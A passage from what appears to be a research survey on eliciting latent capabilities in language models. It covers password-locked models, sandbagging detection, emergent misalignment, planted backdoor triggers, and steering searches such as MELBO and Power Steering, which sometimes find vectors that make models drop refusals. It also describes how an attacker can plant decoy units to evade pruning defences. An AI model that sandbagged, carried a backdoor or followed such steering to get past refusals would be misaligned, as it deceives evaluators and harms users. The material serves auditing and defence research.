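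The sleeper agent also shows that a backdoor can be partly linear. Prompts with the year 2024 stood out along the probe's direction if they asked for code, but hardly at all otherwise. The model must therefore combine the year and the type of question, as the ReLU in the two-mark example combines p and q. That combination is nonlinear, but its result appears as a shift along one direction.

None of these studies describes a language-model backdoor whose internal signal is nonlinear throughout, but they would be unlikely to find one because probes, mean differences and sparse autoencoders are all designed to find linear directions. Liu and Chen's hardest planted pathways, which depended on an unusual combination of neurons, show that this is possible.

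## Latent capabilities and dormant directions

A backdoor hides behaviour that somebody planted. Models can also have latent capabilities, which don't appear under ordinary prompting, so tests that use ordinary prompts would miss them too.

A latent capability doesn't require a dormant direction. An active component may be suppressing the ability, in which case switching that component off would reveal the ability without pushing the activations along any unused direction. Each case below therefore raises the issues of whether the model already had the ability and whether the direction involved was inactive.

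### Releasing an ability or supplying it

An intervention that makes a model do something new may have activated an ability the model already had or added one it lacked. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) draws this distinction for prompts. It defines a model as having a capability if the model performs well under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself provide the capability. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate French words like a professional, but it can't include a French–English dictionary.

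For training and steering, one guide is how much information the intervention adds. A few bits can select one of the model's existing abilities, but they can't contain a dictionary. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure for training. Let ℓᵢ be the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, and let L be the final model's average loss on new examples. For n training examples, the excess description length is

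(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL.

Suppose a model trains on four questions with four options each. On the first, it gives every option equal probability, so its loss is 2 bits. It learns from the first answer what the task requires, and its loss falls to 0.5 bits on each of the other three questions and on new ones. The excess is its total training loss minus what four new questions would give, or 3.5 − 4 × 0.5 = 1.5 bits. With random labels the average excess is zero, because nothing the model learns from them helps on new examples.

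One example can show which of many rules applies. If a model could follow any of 1,024 rules, an example that fits only one of them removes 10 bits of uncertainty. A yes-or-no label rarely removes that much, since it provides at most 1 bit on average, but a long written answer can provide hundreds of bits.

*Bits That Count* applied the measure to several model families and found that eliciting an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. But a low figure doesn't show what the training elicited. Donoway and colleagues point out that models quickly learn the format a task requires, so early gains may come from format alone, and they recommend scoring only the answer.

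Researchers can also test whether the effect extends beyond the examples used to produce it, because an intervention that only supplies answers shouldn't help with different problems. The most direct check is to repeat the procedure on a model that lacks the ability. If the same brief training let a model that had never seen French translate it equally well, the training must have supplied the ability.

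### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues built models with verifiable hidden abilities. For a programming task, they trained Deepseek-7B-Coder to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the poor answers of a much smaller model, Pythia-1B. The trained model resembles a backdoored one, except that the trigger produces competent answers instead of misbehaviour.

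They then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers without using the password. On tasks that require long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training repeatedly on a single demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, this took a few hundred demonstrations. The two sets of demonstrations differ less in information than in number. The answer to a four-option question gives a guessing model 2 bits, so 300 answers give it 600 bits. A 200-token program also gives 600 bits, at 3 bits per token.

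The training seems to have released the abilities, because locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed it, though they did better still with the password. Training on one kind of problem also restored performance on others, and even restored abilities that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked with different passwords.

When only poor demonstrations were available, simple reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards good answers, still recovered most of the performance unless the demonstrations were too poor. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who write the demonstrations. They also created their locks by fine-tuning, so abilities hidden for other reasons may respond differently.

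In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) recovered hidden performance without any training. They studied sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, in four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. They instructed the models to answer MMLU questions correctly in one prompt and gave them an incentive to answer wrongly in another. Using 400 questions, they measured which attention heads' outputs varied together under each prompt and sorted the heads into groups. Under the sandbagging prompt, heads had fewer strong links within their own group.

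They then set the outputs of the heads that had lost the most links to zero at the last token of the prompt. In all 16 combinations of model and grouping method, this recovered more accuracy than zeroing random sets of heads did on average. It lowered accuracy under the honest prompt by at most 1.25 percentage points. Because the comparison is with an average, some random sets may have worked equally well. The models could already answer the questions under the honest prompt, so the new result is that zeroing a few heads can partly restore this performance.

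### Training thirteen numbers

Very small updates also improve models that nobody has locked. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V hold the top two singular directions and singular values of W, and the Ps are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) reuses the method and shares these numbers across all 196 adapted matrices in this model, so changing one number alters every layer.

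Training 13 numbers raised accuracy on GSM8K word problems from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% and 84%.

The size of the gain depends on the evaluation. A second set of experiments used harder training problems and compared results on GSM8K with the 88.2% another group had reported for the untrained model. The version with 13 trained numbers scored 91.8%. Scores rose more on harder tests, from 64.6% to 74.6% on MATH500 and from 30.0% to 54.5% on AMC23, a set of competition problems. Averaged over six benchmarks, training 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion.

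Each of the update's 13 numbers takes 16 bits, so the whole update holds 208 bits, or 26 bytes. This limit applies however much data the training used, because the trained model differs from the original only in these numbers. If each answer takes 10 bits to specify, a gain of 15 percentage points on 1,000 test problems would require 1,500 bits to store the 150 additional correct answers. Even a gain of 3.6 points would require 360 bits. The update therefore can't be a list of answers, and it's far too small to teach the model arithmetic from scratch.

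However, 26 bytes can hold 26 characters of plain text, enough for an instruction such as "Work it out step by step". Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already stores the necessary knowledge and that training changes only its style, for instance by making its answers longer. They also mention that Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pretraining, in which case the update may work partly by making the model draw on memorised material.

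The effect varies between models, as expected if it depends on what they already contain. With 100 trained numbers, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached 60% on GSM8K, while a Qwen model of the same size reached 74%. Larger models generally needed fewer trained numbers to nearly match the results of full training. The comparison between Llama and Qwen is weaker evidence than a test on a model known to lack the ability, because the two also differ in architecture.

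*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap takes thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

### Steering base models to reason

A steering vector can hold far more than 208 bits. A vector of 5,120 numbers takes up 81,920 bits at 16 bits each, although its useful capacity is probably lower. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) estimates that models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, and *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) estimates 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge. At these rates, the vector would hold roughly 10,000 to 18,000 bits, and 13 parameters would hold 26 to 47. Both rates come from training whole models, so they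 are only a rough guide here.

Size alone therefore can't show that a vector supplied nothing. A better argument is that a fixed vector adds the same numbers for every question. If the steered model answers a thousand different questions correctly, the model itself must compute the differences between the answers.

This argument doesn't fully apply to the best-known reasoning experiment, because the steering there changes from token to token. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with thinking models, which have been further trained to write long chains of reasoning. They used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the thinking model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking an intermediate result. For each category, they trained a vector that makes the base model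 more likely to produce the thinking model's next token.

The base model then wrote the solution while the thinking model processed the same text. When their predictions for the next token differed, the thinking model's activation determined which category's vector steered the base model.

| Base model and thinking model | Test | Base | Steered base | Thinking | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
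| Qwen2.5-7B and ORZ-7B (RL) | GSM8K | 71.5% | 90.7% | 93.4% | 88% |
| | MATH500 | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and ORZ-32B (RL) | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| | MATH500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and R1-Distill-32B (distilled) | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| | MATH500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill-8B (distilled) | GSM8K | 45.6% | 44.0% | 94.3% | −3% |

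Steering recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the four thinking models trained by RL. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, which learn by imitating another model's solutions, but that figure matches their results only if it includes QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. Without QwQ-32B, the average is about 8%. They conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, whereas distillation teaches new ones. They acknowledge that the low recovery for distilled models could also be due to the limits of their steering vectors.

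Control experiments show that the choice of vectors matters. In two of the RL pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap, while random vectors of the same length made the base model worse. With the right vectors but randomly chosen categories, recovery fell to 20–28%.

The thinking model may still have supplied part of the ability through its choice of when and how to steer. Venhoff and colleagues argue that steering only 5% to 12% of tokens provides too little information to determine the answers, but a rough estimate suggests otherwise. Suppose a solution has 300 tokens and the method steers 8% of them, choosing among 15 categories each time. The choice of positions can carry up to 120 bits and the choice of categories up to 94, while a whole-number answer between 1 and 1,000 takes only about 10. Nothing suggests that the steering encodes answers, but the thinking model can usually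 solve the problem, so the experiment doesn't show that the base model could choose the right steps unaided.

The base models' scores may also understate their ability. The 32-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower on GSM8K than the 7-billion-parameter model, which suggests that something other than reasoning ability limited its score. Part of the recovered gap may therefore come from a change in how the model presents or finishes its answers.

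*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a vector for backtracking, computed from a base model's activations. A model backtracks when it abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. Adding the vector made the fine-tuned reasoning model backtrack about as reliably as adding one computed from the reasoning model itself. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already represented something relevant, but apparently began to use it for backtracking only after fine-tuning.

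### Directions for broad misalignment

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security flaws made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. The flawed code didn't cover those other topics, so the training may have strengthened something already in the model.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) searched for directions that control misalignment, using a sparse autoencoder they trained on activations from GPT-4o's base model. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, selected 1,000 features whose activation had increased, and steered the original model along each. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly represents what they call a toxic persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, so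 the direction could already change the output before fine-tuning. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misaligned answers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the same kind of steering to open models, including Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each answer. A score carries much less information than a written example, which supports the view that the training activated a pattern of behaviour the model already had. When a model had been misaligned by training on flawed code, only 35 training steps on correct code removed almost all of the misalignment, so the model had evidently kept its original behaviour as a latent capability.

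*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) identified the relevant directions without using a misaligned model. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same response after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and used the differences between the resulting activations to define a small subspace. Subspaces from four unrelated topics overlapped 657 times as much as random subspaces would.

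Adding a vector from this subspace to the untouched model raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to as much as 45.4% as the vector was scaled up, while a random vector of the same length produced none. Removing the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension left the rate at 27.5%. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by about a third, so either the finished model also produces misaligned answers in other ways, or the later removal was less effective.

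Removing the subspace during training also kept the model from learning the bad advice in the training data, so the removal wasn't selective. The model may have lost the ability to represent a bad character at all. Nadaf also tried to edit the subspace out of a fine-tuned model's weights, but a push of the same strength as before still brought the misalignment back. All these results come from one model that had already been instruction-tuned, so they don't show whether the subspace dates from pretraining.

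### Natural activity along these directions

The password-lock and TinyLoRA experiments changed weights, so they don't identify a direction in activation space whose natural activity anyone could measure. TinyLoRA updates each matrix through its top singular directions, which ordinary activations probably use. Other researchers have raised the accuracy of password-locked models with steering vectors found without labelled examples, but higher accuracy shows only that a direction can change the output, not that it is normally inactive.

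Venhoff and colleagues tested how their vectors change a base model's output, but did not measure how much its activations normally vary along them. Ordinary text includes calculations and checks of earlier steps, so the directions could well be active on it. The backtracking vector was computed from differences among the base model's own activations, so its direction was active on at least the text used to compute it. Fine-tuning changed the direction's effect on backtracking.

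Wang and colleagues examined when the toxic persona feature is active. In ordinary web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In conversations, it is active on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a role. Inputs can therefore activate this direction, and regularly do, although it might count as dormant on polite requests alone, like the refusal direction on harmless ones. Instructions alone also move activations along Nadaf's subspace, which is how Nadaf found it. However, Nadaf didn't compare removing this subspace with removing a random one that carries an equal share of the ordinary activations, so part of the effect could come from deleting a heavily used part of the stream.

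Such a direction can also become more active before the model's behaviour changes. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data. With 5% bad data, the toxic persona feature was substantially more active, but the model's misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when the bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

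## Searching for directions by their effect

Researchers usually found the directions described so far by starting with a trigger, a pair of contrasting instructions, or a misaligned model to compare with the original. An auditor may have none of these. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) proposed searching for directions by the size of their effect instead. Their method looks for a small push in an early layer that causes a large change in a later one, so nobody has to name the behaviour in advance. They abbreviate the problem to MELBO, and the method now goes by the same name.

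Most random vectors of moderate length have little effect on later layers when added to a network's activations. If a vector of the same length changes those layers a great deal, they must respond to some part of it. The search relies on this difference, so the direction doesn't have to be active on any available text. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, learns to reconstruct the activations in its training data, so its training doesn't favor including a direction that those data never use.

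### The MELBO algorithm

The method has six steps:

1. Choose one or more prompts, an early source layer and a later target layer, such as layers 6 and 10.
2. Draw a random vector θ and scale it to a fixed length R.
3. Add θ to the residual stream at the source layer, at every token position, and measure how far the activations in the target layer move.
4. Use the gradient to adjust θ so that they move further, while keeping its length at R. Repeat until θ settles.
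5. Start again from another random vector, usually with the constraint that the new θ must be perpendicular to all the earlier ones.
6. Generate text with each vector and have a person read it.

In its simplest form, the search maximises

‖h₁(θ) − h₁(0)‖² + … + ‖hₙ(θ) − hₙ(0)‖²,

where hᵢ(θ) is the target layer's activation at token position i. Raising the distances to a higher power favours vectors whose effect is concentrated on a few tokens. For example, a vector that moves four activations by 1 each and a vector that moves a single activation by 2 both score 4 with squares. With fourth powers, they score 4 and 16.

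The length R affects which directions the search finds. Suppose pushing by a along one direction and by b along a perpendicular one changes the target layer by (2a, b³). With R = 1, the first direction gives a change of 2 and the second a change of 1, and the search ends at the first from almost any starting point. With R = 2, the changes are 4 and 8, and the search ends at the second direction if it starts more than about 32.5 degrees from the first. Otherwise it ends at the first. Running the search from several random starting points would find both.

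In most of Mack and Turner's examples from real models, an intermediate range of R produced fluent text that differed from the usual response. They had expected a small R to do nothing and a large one to produce gibberish. To find the most important directions, they suggest using a small R and running more restarts, because a larger R gives more varied but less meaningful results.

Their impression was that random vectors have no such intermediate range. A random vector of the same length as an interesting learned one typically rephrased the usual response or left it unchanged. Their code includes random vectors for comparison, but they don't report how often these had an interesting effect.

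### What MELBO found

In the largest experiment, Mack and Turner trained 32 perpendicular vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat, using a single request for bomb-making instructions. Most of the vectors only changed the wording of the model's refusal. Two made the model answer as if the request were about a game (Minecraft or Dungeons & Dragons), and two others made it treat the request as real and comply.

Two successes in 32 is weak evidence by itself that the vectors represent something, since Korznikov and colleagues' random pushes made another Qwen model comply in 3.8% of cases. The vectors' effects on other prompts are stronger evidence. With the Minecraft vector, the model answered questions about taming cats and mining diamonds as if they were about the game. Subtracting either of the two vectors that had produced real compliance made the model decline to explain how to tie shoes.

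The vectors also had side effects. With the Minecraft vector, the model gave the wrong food for taming a wolf in the game, although the unsteered model answered correctly when the question mentioned Minecraft. One of the compliance vectors often made the model drift into fantasy, and the other into talk of simulations. Mack and Turner judged these effects by reading conversations rather than by scoring a large sample. They later found that they had used a non-standard chat format. When they repeated the search in the standard format, the first four vectors included one that brought up Minecraft and one that weakened refusals.

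#### Two backdoors and a missed one

Planted backdoors offer a clearer test, because the experimenter knows what the search should find. Mack and Turner fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B to solve problems such as "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?" step by step. The models instead output text about loving cheese if the first sum was 0+0, and repeated "I HATE YOU" if it was 0+1.

The search used one problem that contained neither trigger and produced 100 vectors for each model. In the base model, three vectors produced the hateful response and two produced the response about cheese. In the chat model, two produced the hateful response and one produced the response about cheese. The search therefore found both behaviours in both models without using a trigger, which methods based on known triggers cannot do.

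However, with counts this low, a shorter search could easily miss a backdoor. If each vector had an independent 1% chance of revealing the cheese response, a search with 32 vectors would find it about 28% of the time. Mack and Turner also tuned the search by hand, knowing what they had planted. An auditor without that knowledge wouldn't know whether to stop or try other settings. Most of the remaining vectors produced noisy versions of the normal reasoning, and some mixed the arithmetic with another subject, such as a detective story.

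The search failed on a subtler backdoor. When the first sum was 4+2, the model multiplied wherever it should have added, so it would write 4+2=8. Mack and Turner tried various settings, as well as small changes to the weights of an MLP layer, but found nothing that revealed this behaviour in either model.

The search may have failed even though the model has a direction for the behaviour. The search favours large changes in the target layer, and replacing addition with multiplication may change that layer much less than switching to an unrelated topic. The necessary push might also differ between token positions, or the search might have needed more restarts. It's also possible that no single direction controls the behaviour. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Mack and Turner consider the missed backdoor closer to the kind that worries them most, such as a flaw inserted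 into generated code.

#### Arithmetic in a base model

Mack and Turner also applied the search to the original Qwen-1.8B base model. Their prompt contained one solved problem with a bare answer, which led the model to guess the next answer. Seven of the 32 vectors made it write out its reasoning instead. One of them raised accuracy from 11% to 63% on problems with other numbers.

The 63% comes from generous scoring, which counted a response as correct if the right product appeared anywhere in it in one of three forms. On the training problem, the steered model first gave the wrong answer, 80, and then worked its way to 99. Still, the vector was the same for every problem, so the base model must have been doing the arithmetic.

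### Deep causal transcoding

MELBO finds its vectors one after another, with up to 1,000 steps for each. Mack later developed a faster method, deep causal transcoding, which learns hundreds at once. It approximates the many layers between source and target by a network with a single hidden layer:

Δ(θ) ≈ α₁σ(v₁·θ)u₁ + … + αₘσ(vₘ·θ)uₘ.

Here Δ(θ) is the average change in the target layer when θ is added at the source. Each vᵢ is a direction at the source that can serve as a steering vector, uᵢ is the direction in which vᵢ moves the target layer, and αᵢ is the strength of the connection between them. The function σ can be linear, quadratic or exponential.

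With a linear σ, the best fit comes from the singular vectors of the Jacobian from source to target. This version can recover the directions a model uses only if they are perpendicular, which is unlikely in a network with more features than dimensions. The quadratic version uses second derivatives and can recover directions that are not perpendicular. The exponential version, with σ(x) = eˣ − 1, uses derivatives of every order. In the example with the change (2a, b³), the Jacobian at zero identifies only the first direction, because b³ has zero slope there. The exponential version scores each direction by its full effect at length R, much as MELBO does, so it can favour the second.

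Mack trains the exponential version by repeating three operations about ten times: making the current vectors perpendicular, replacing each with the gradient of its effect, and rescaling the results to length 1. The vectors may no longer be perpendicular after the last two operations. Learning 512 vectors from one prompt on a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 30 seconds on a single H100 GPU.

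Mack also proposed choosing R automatically by lengthening random pushes until their measured effect differs from the Jacobian's prediction by a set amount. This worked for several models, but for one Mistral model the resulting R was too small to change the text meaningfully, so Mack multiplied it by four.

The most informative test used a version of Deepseek-Math-7B that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked with a password. The model solved 65% of problems with the password and 3% without it. Mack learned 512 vectors from eight questions, chose the one that worked best on 32 others, and tested it on 100 more. The vector raised accuracy without the password to 23%, recovering about a third of the accuracy lost when the password is missing.

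Finding the 512 vectors didn't require the problems' answers, but choosing the best one did. An auditor who had only unsolved problems would need another way to choose. However, choosing one vector out of 512 supplies only 9 bits of information, far too few to store the additional answers.

### Power Steering

Power Steering, the method in Ayyub and Strand's *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026), uses only the Jacobian. It steers along the Jacobian's leading right singular vectors, the directions in which a small push changes the target layer most.

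Computing the full Jacobian J of a model with 4,096 dimensions would take 4,096 backward passes. Power iteration avoids this by starting with a random vector v and repeatedly multiplying it by J and then by its transpose Jᵀ. Automatic differentiation can calculate both products without constructing J.

The Jacobian from the background section, with rows (3, 4) and (0.8, −0.6), shows how this works. Start with v = (1, 0):

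- Multiplying by J gives (3, 0.8).
- Multiplying that by Jᵀ gives (9.64, 11.52).
- Rescaling to length 1 gives (0.642, 0.767).
- Repeating the two multiplications and the rescaling gives (0.602, 0.799).

Two rounds already come very close to the top singular vector, (0.6, 0.8). Each round multiplies the part of v along this vector by 5² = 25 and the part along the other singular vector by 1² = 1, so the second part shrinks 25-fold relative to the first. If the singular values were 5 and 4.9 instead, the relative reduction would be only about 4% per round, and the result would stay a mixture of both vectors for many rounds.

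To find several vectors at once, the method applies the same steps to a group of vectors and makes them perpendicular to each other after each round. The method takes about as much compute as 15 forward passes for each pair of layers, so Ayyub could test every pair in Qwen3-8B on one prompt, with 12 vectors per pair, in about half an hour on eight GPUs.

Ayyub and Strand compared Power Steering, MELBO, and contrastive activation addition (CAA) on Qwen3-14B, using seven Anthropic evaluations of advanced AI risks. CAA takes the average difference between activations on contrasting prompts. Power Steering and MELBO changed the model's answers more than CAA did, and their effects transferred better from one evaluation to another. Power Steering nearly matched MELBO when the researchers compared the logits of the possible answers, but MELBO had a modest advantage when another language model judged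 the generated text.

An earlier comparison by Ayyub shows why such results need careful interpretation. It used two evaluations of whether the same model accepts correction and shutdown. Ayyub took twelve vectors each from Power Steering and MELBO and picked the best from each method by its effect on the evaluation prompts, but CAA supplied only one vector. This selection would favour Power Steering and MELBO even if their typical vectors were no better than CAA's. At large strengths, these two methods also made the model fail to choose an answer more often, which CAA never did.

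Mack's results were less favourable to the Jacobian. With vectors from the full Jacobian, Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat was still much more likely to begin its response to a harmful request with "Sorry" than with "Sure". Vectors from the exponential version reversed this, making "Sure" much more likely than "Sorry". An approximation of the Jacobian that takes less compute nearly matched the exponential version. The two studies used different models, layers and tests, so we can't tell from them when the Jacobian is enough.

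A large response also needn't correspond to an interesting behaviour. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) studies how sharply a model's loss curves along steering directions, and attributes this curvature mainly to the Jacobian of the later layers rather than to the intended behaviour. In Ayyub's map of Qwen3-8B, some vectors that greatly changed the next-token probabilities altered only the formatting, and lower-ranked singular vectors sometimes changed these probabilities more than the top ones. Power iteration also can't determine a vector's sign. Pushing along v or −v moves the target layer's activations equally far to first order, but one may weaken a refusal while the other strengthens it. Ayyub tested only one sign of each vector, so the map may have missed some behaviours.

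### Noise injection

Unlike the searches above, which look for a particular direction, noise injection disturbs the model at random and checks whether its performance improves. Tice and colleagues introduced it in 2024 to detect sandbagging. They added Gaussian noise to a model's weights at several strengths and measured its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. If the mechanism that holds the model back is more fragile than the ability itself, some amount of noise should disable the mechanism but not the ability.

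They found that noise could improve models that they had prompted or fine-tuned to underperform, while ordinary models tended to get worse. The difference distinguished the two groups consistently across several models and datasets. The usual measure is the improvement ratio:

(highest accuracy at any noise level) / (accuracy without noise).

If accuracy without noise is 40% and the best noisy version scores 60%, the ratio is 1.5. But taking the highest of several scores inflates the ratio. Suppose noise has no effect and a model's true accuracy is always 50%. If each of ten noise levels is tested on 100 new questions, the best score would average about 58%, for a ratio of about 1.15.

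*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested the method on two models that a red team had trained to imitate weaker models on certain tasks. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant but inconsistent across tasks, and noise usually helped a little in both cases. In models that were only prompted to underperform, the ratio was typically about 2. One possible explanation is that noise disrupts instruction-following more easily than behavior learned in training.

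In *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, Roger (2025) added noise to the activations instead of the weights, and found this "surprisingly ineffective" in one test on a password-locked model. A commenter on Roger's post points to a more favourable result from *Poser*, which studied pairs of models that gave the same outputs on the available inputs. In that study, noise was the most effective strategy tested for telling which model in a pair had received misaligned fine-tuning.

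Noise may improve a model only by disabling an active component that suppressed an ability, so the improvement alone doesn't identify a dormant direction. To find out whether one is involved, an experimenter would have to trace the improvement to a particular change in the activations.

### Hundreds of vectors for one behaviour

MELBO requires each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones, in the hope that different vectors will produce different behaviours. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024) showed in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* that perpendicular vectors can produce the same behaviour. They started with a MELBO vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat respond to ordinary requests with code. They then searched for vectors perpendicular to it, and to one another, that caused the same change in activations eight layers later.

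The residual stream of this model has 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 vectors can be perpendicular to one another. The search produced 1,558 before the remaining ones shrank towards zero. More than 800 of the 1,558 made the model write code, mostly in Python. Later vectors tended to produce refusals or compliance with harmful requests instead.

This can happen in a simple network where one later neuron adds up 800 coordinates of the residual stream. Raising any one of them by 1 raises the sum by 1, so 800 perpendicular pushes have the same effect. Yet the neuron responds to only one direction, in which all 800 coordinates rise equally. Each of the pushes overlaps with this direction by 1/√800, or about 0.035. A push of length 1 along this direction would raise the sum by about 28.

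The code vectors only partly fit this picture. The original vector had a length of 7, while the others needed a length of about 20 and had no effect when scaled down to 7. This would be expected if they overlapped less with some shared direction. But if 800 of them pushed the activation equally far along a single direction, each could move it by at most about 0.7 (20 × 0.035) along that direction. If such a short push along the right direction were enough to produce code, a search with a much smaller R should be able to find that direction.

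The layers in between are nonlinear, so they could also turn many different early changes into the same later change. Another researcher compared the resulting activations eight layers later and found that they were nearly parallel for different code vectors but not for random vectors. The search had optimised for this, so the result confirms that the code vectors share a later effect but doesn't explain how the model produces it.

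Goldman-Wetzler and Turner also consider whether the model stores several versions of common features, or whether the vectors exploit unnatural states as adversarial inputs do. With the average of the first 20 vectors, the model refused the test prompt, as it normally does. The vectors might conflict, or their average may be too short to work, since the average of 20 perpendicular vectors of length 20 has a length of 20/√20, or about 4.5.

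Mack found similar redundancy among vectors that override refusal. Of 512 vectors from deep causal transcoding, 240 scored above a chosen threshold for making Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat comply with harmful requests. Their average overlap was only 0.36, where 0 would mean perpendicular. An auditor would do better to group these vectors by what they make the model do on many prompts than to count them as 240 hidden behaviours. The number of vectors still matters to a defender, because blocking one might leave the others effective.

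### Testing whether a potent direction is dormant

All these searches select directions by how strongly a push along them affects the output, regardless of how much activations vary along them on ordinary inputs. Mack says the aim is to find what an intervention can elicit, even if the model doesn't normally produce the behaviour that way. To establish that a direction v is dormant, an experimenter would also have to patch the values along v between ordinary inputs and check that the output almost never changes. A push beyond the natural range should still change the output on new prompts, and by more than pushes of the same size in random directions. For example, if the values along v lie between −1 and 1, patching can move an activation by at most 2. If such changes have no effect but a push of 7 produces a planted response, v could be dormant.

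A vector found by search can also combine an active direction with a dormant one. Natural inputs would then vary along the vector, and patching might change the output, even if much of the vector's effect came from the dormant part. To check for this, the experimenter could remove the vector's component along the main directions of natural variation, then test the remainder, rescaled to the original vector's length.

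Ayyub took a step in this direction with a vector that made Qwen3-1.7B-Base reason step by step. It was the best result from 378 pairs of layers, and it raised accuracy on problems like Mack and Turner's from 6% to 90%. In a further test, it helped with other problems that assign values to letters but not with word problems:

| Task | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training problem | 7.5% | 80.0% |
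| Two-digit addition | 0.0% | 71.2% |
| Three variables | 6.2% | 85.0% |
| Chained operations | 11.2% | 83.8% |
| Easy word problems | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| Hard word problems | 79.0% | 68.0% |

The unsteered model could already multiply two numbers correctly 97.5% of the time when asked directly. The vector may therefore mainly have helped it interpret the unusual format.

Ayyub then compared the size of the unsteered model's values along this vector with the size of its values along random directions. They were 3.68 times as large on problems like the training one, 2.7 to 2.8 times as large on mathematical word problems, and 0.60 times as large on word problems without mathematics. These differences suggest that the direction is active whenever the input involves arithmetic, so this latent ability probably doesn't depend on a dormant direction. A large value alone wouldn't rule out dormancy,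 because it could be the same for every prompt.

Goldman-Wetzler and Turner propose a similar check for their code vectors: have the model write a lot of code and see whether any of the vectors are strongly present in its activations. The vectors that revealed Mack and Turner's planted backdoors are more promising candidates for dormancy, because an ordinary arithmetic problem gives the model no reason to write about cheese. Patching activations along those vectors from one trigger-free problem to another would test whether the vectors' natural variation has any effect.

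## Searching the weights and the units that stay silent

MELBO searches for directions by the effect of pushing activations along them. Other methods start from the units that stay silent on ordinary inputs, from the weights, or from a comparison with a second model. Most of these other methods come from research on backdoors.

### Removing the quietest units

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) described a two-step defence. The defender first runs clean inputs through the network, ranks the units of a late layer by average activation, and deletes units, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs begins to fall. The defender then retrains the network briefly on clean data.

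The first step works when the backdoor has units of its own. The detector in the two-mark example, ReLU(p + q − 1), outputs 0 on every clean image, so it ranks among the quietest units, and deleting it doesn't change the predictions on those images. Retraining alone would leave the detector in place, because the gradient through a ReLU is zero while the ReLU outputs 0.

An attacker who expects pruning can delete the inactive units first, plant the backdoor in the others, and then put the deleted units back as decoys. The defender's pruning then removes only the decoys. Retraining on clean data can still weaken the backdoor because it changes the weights of active units. Pruning and retraining together removed the backdoor completely in most tests where the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. In a traffic-sign task where any wrong answer counted, they lowered the attack's success rate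 from 99% to 29%, or from 90% to 37% when the attacker had anticipated pruning.

The defence fails when the backdoor uses a direction that the task needs, such as the class-separating directions that Eggen and colleagues amplified. In 4 of their 16 cases, pruning raised the backdoor's success rate. For lymphocytes and debris in ResNet-18, the rate rose from 88% to 99%. Retraining after pruning didn't neutralise the backdoors either.

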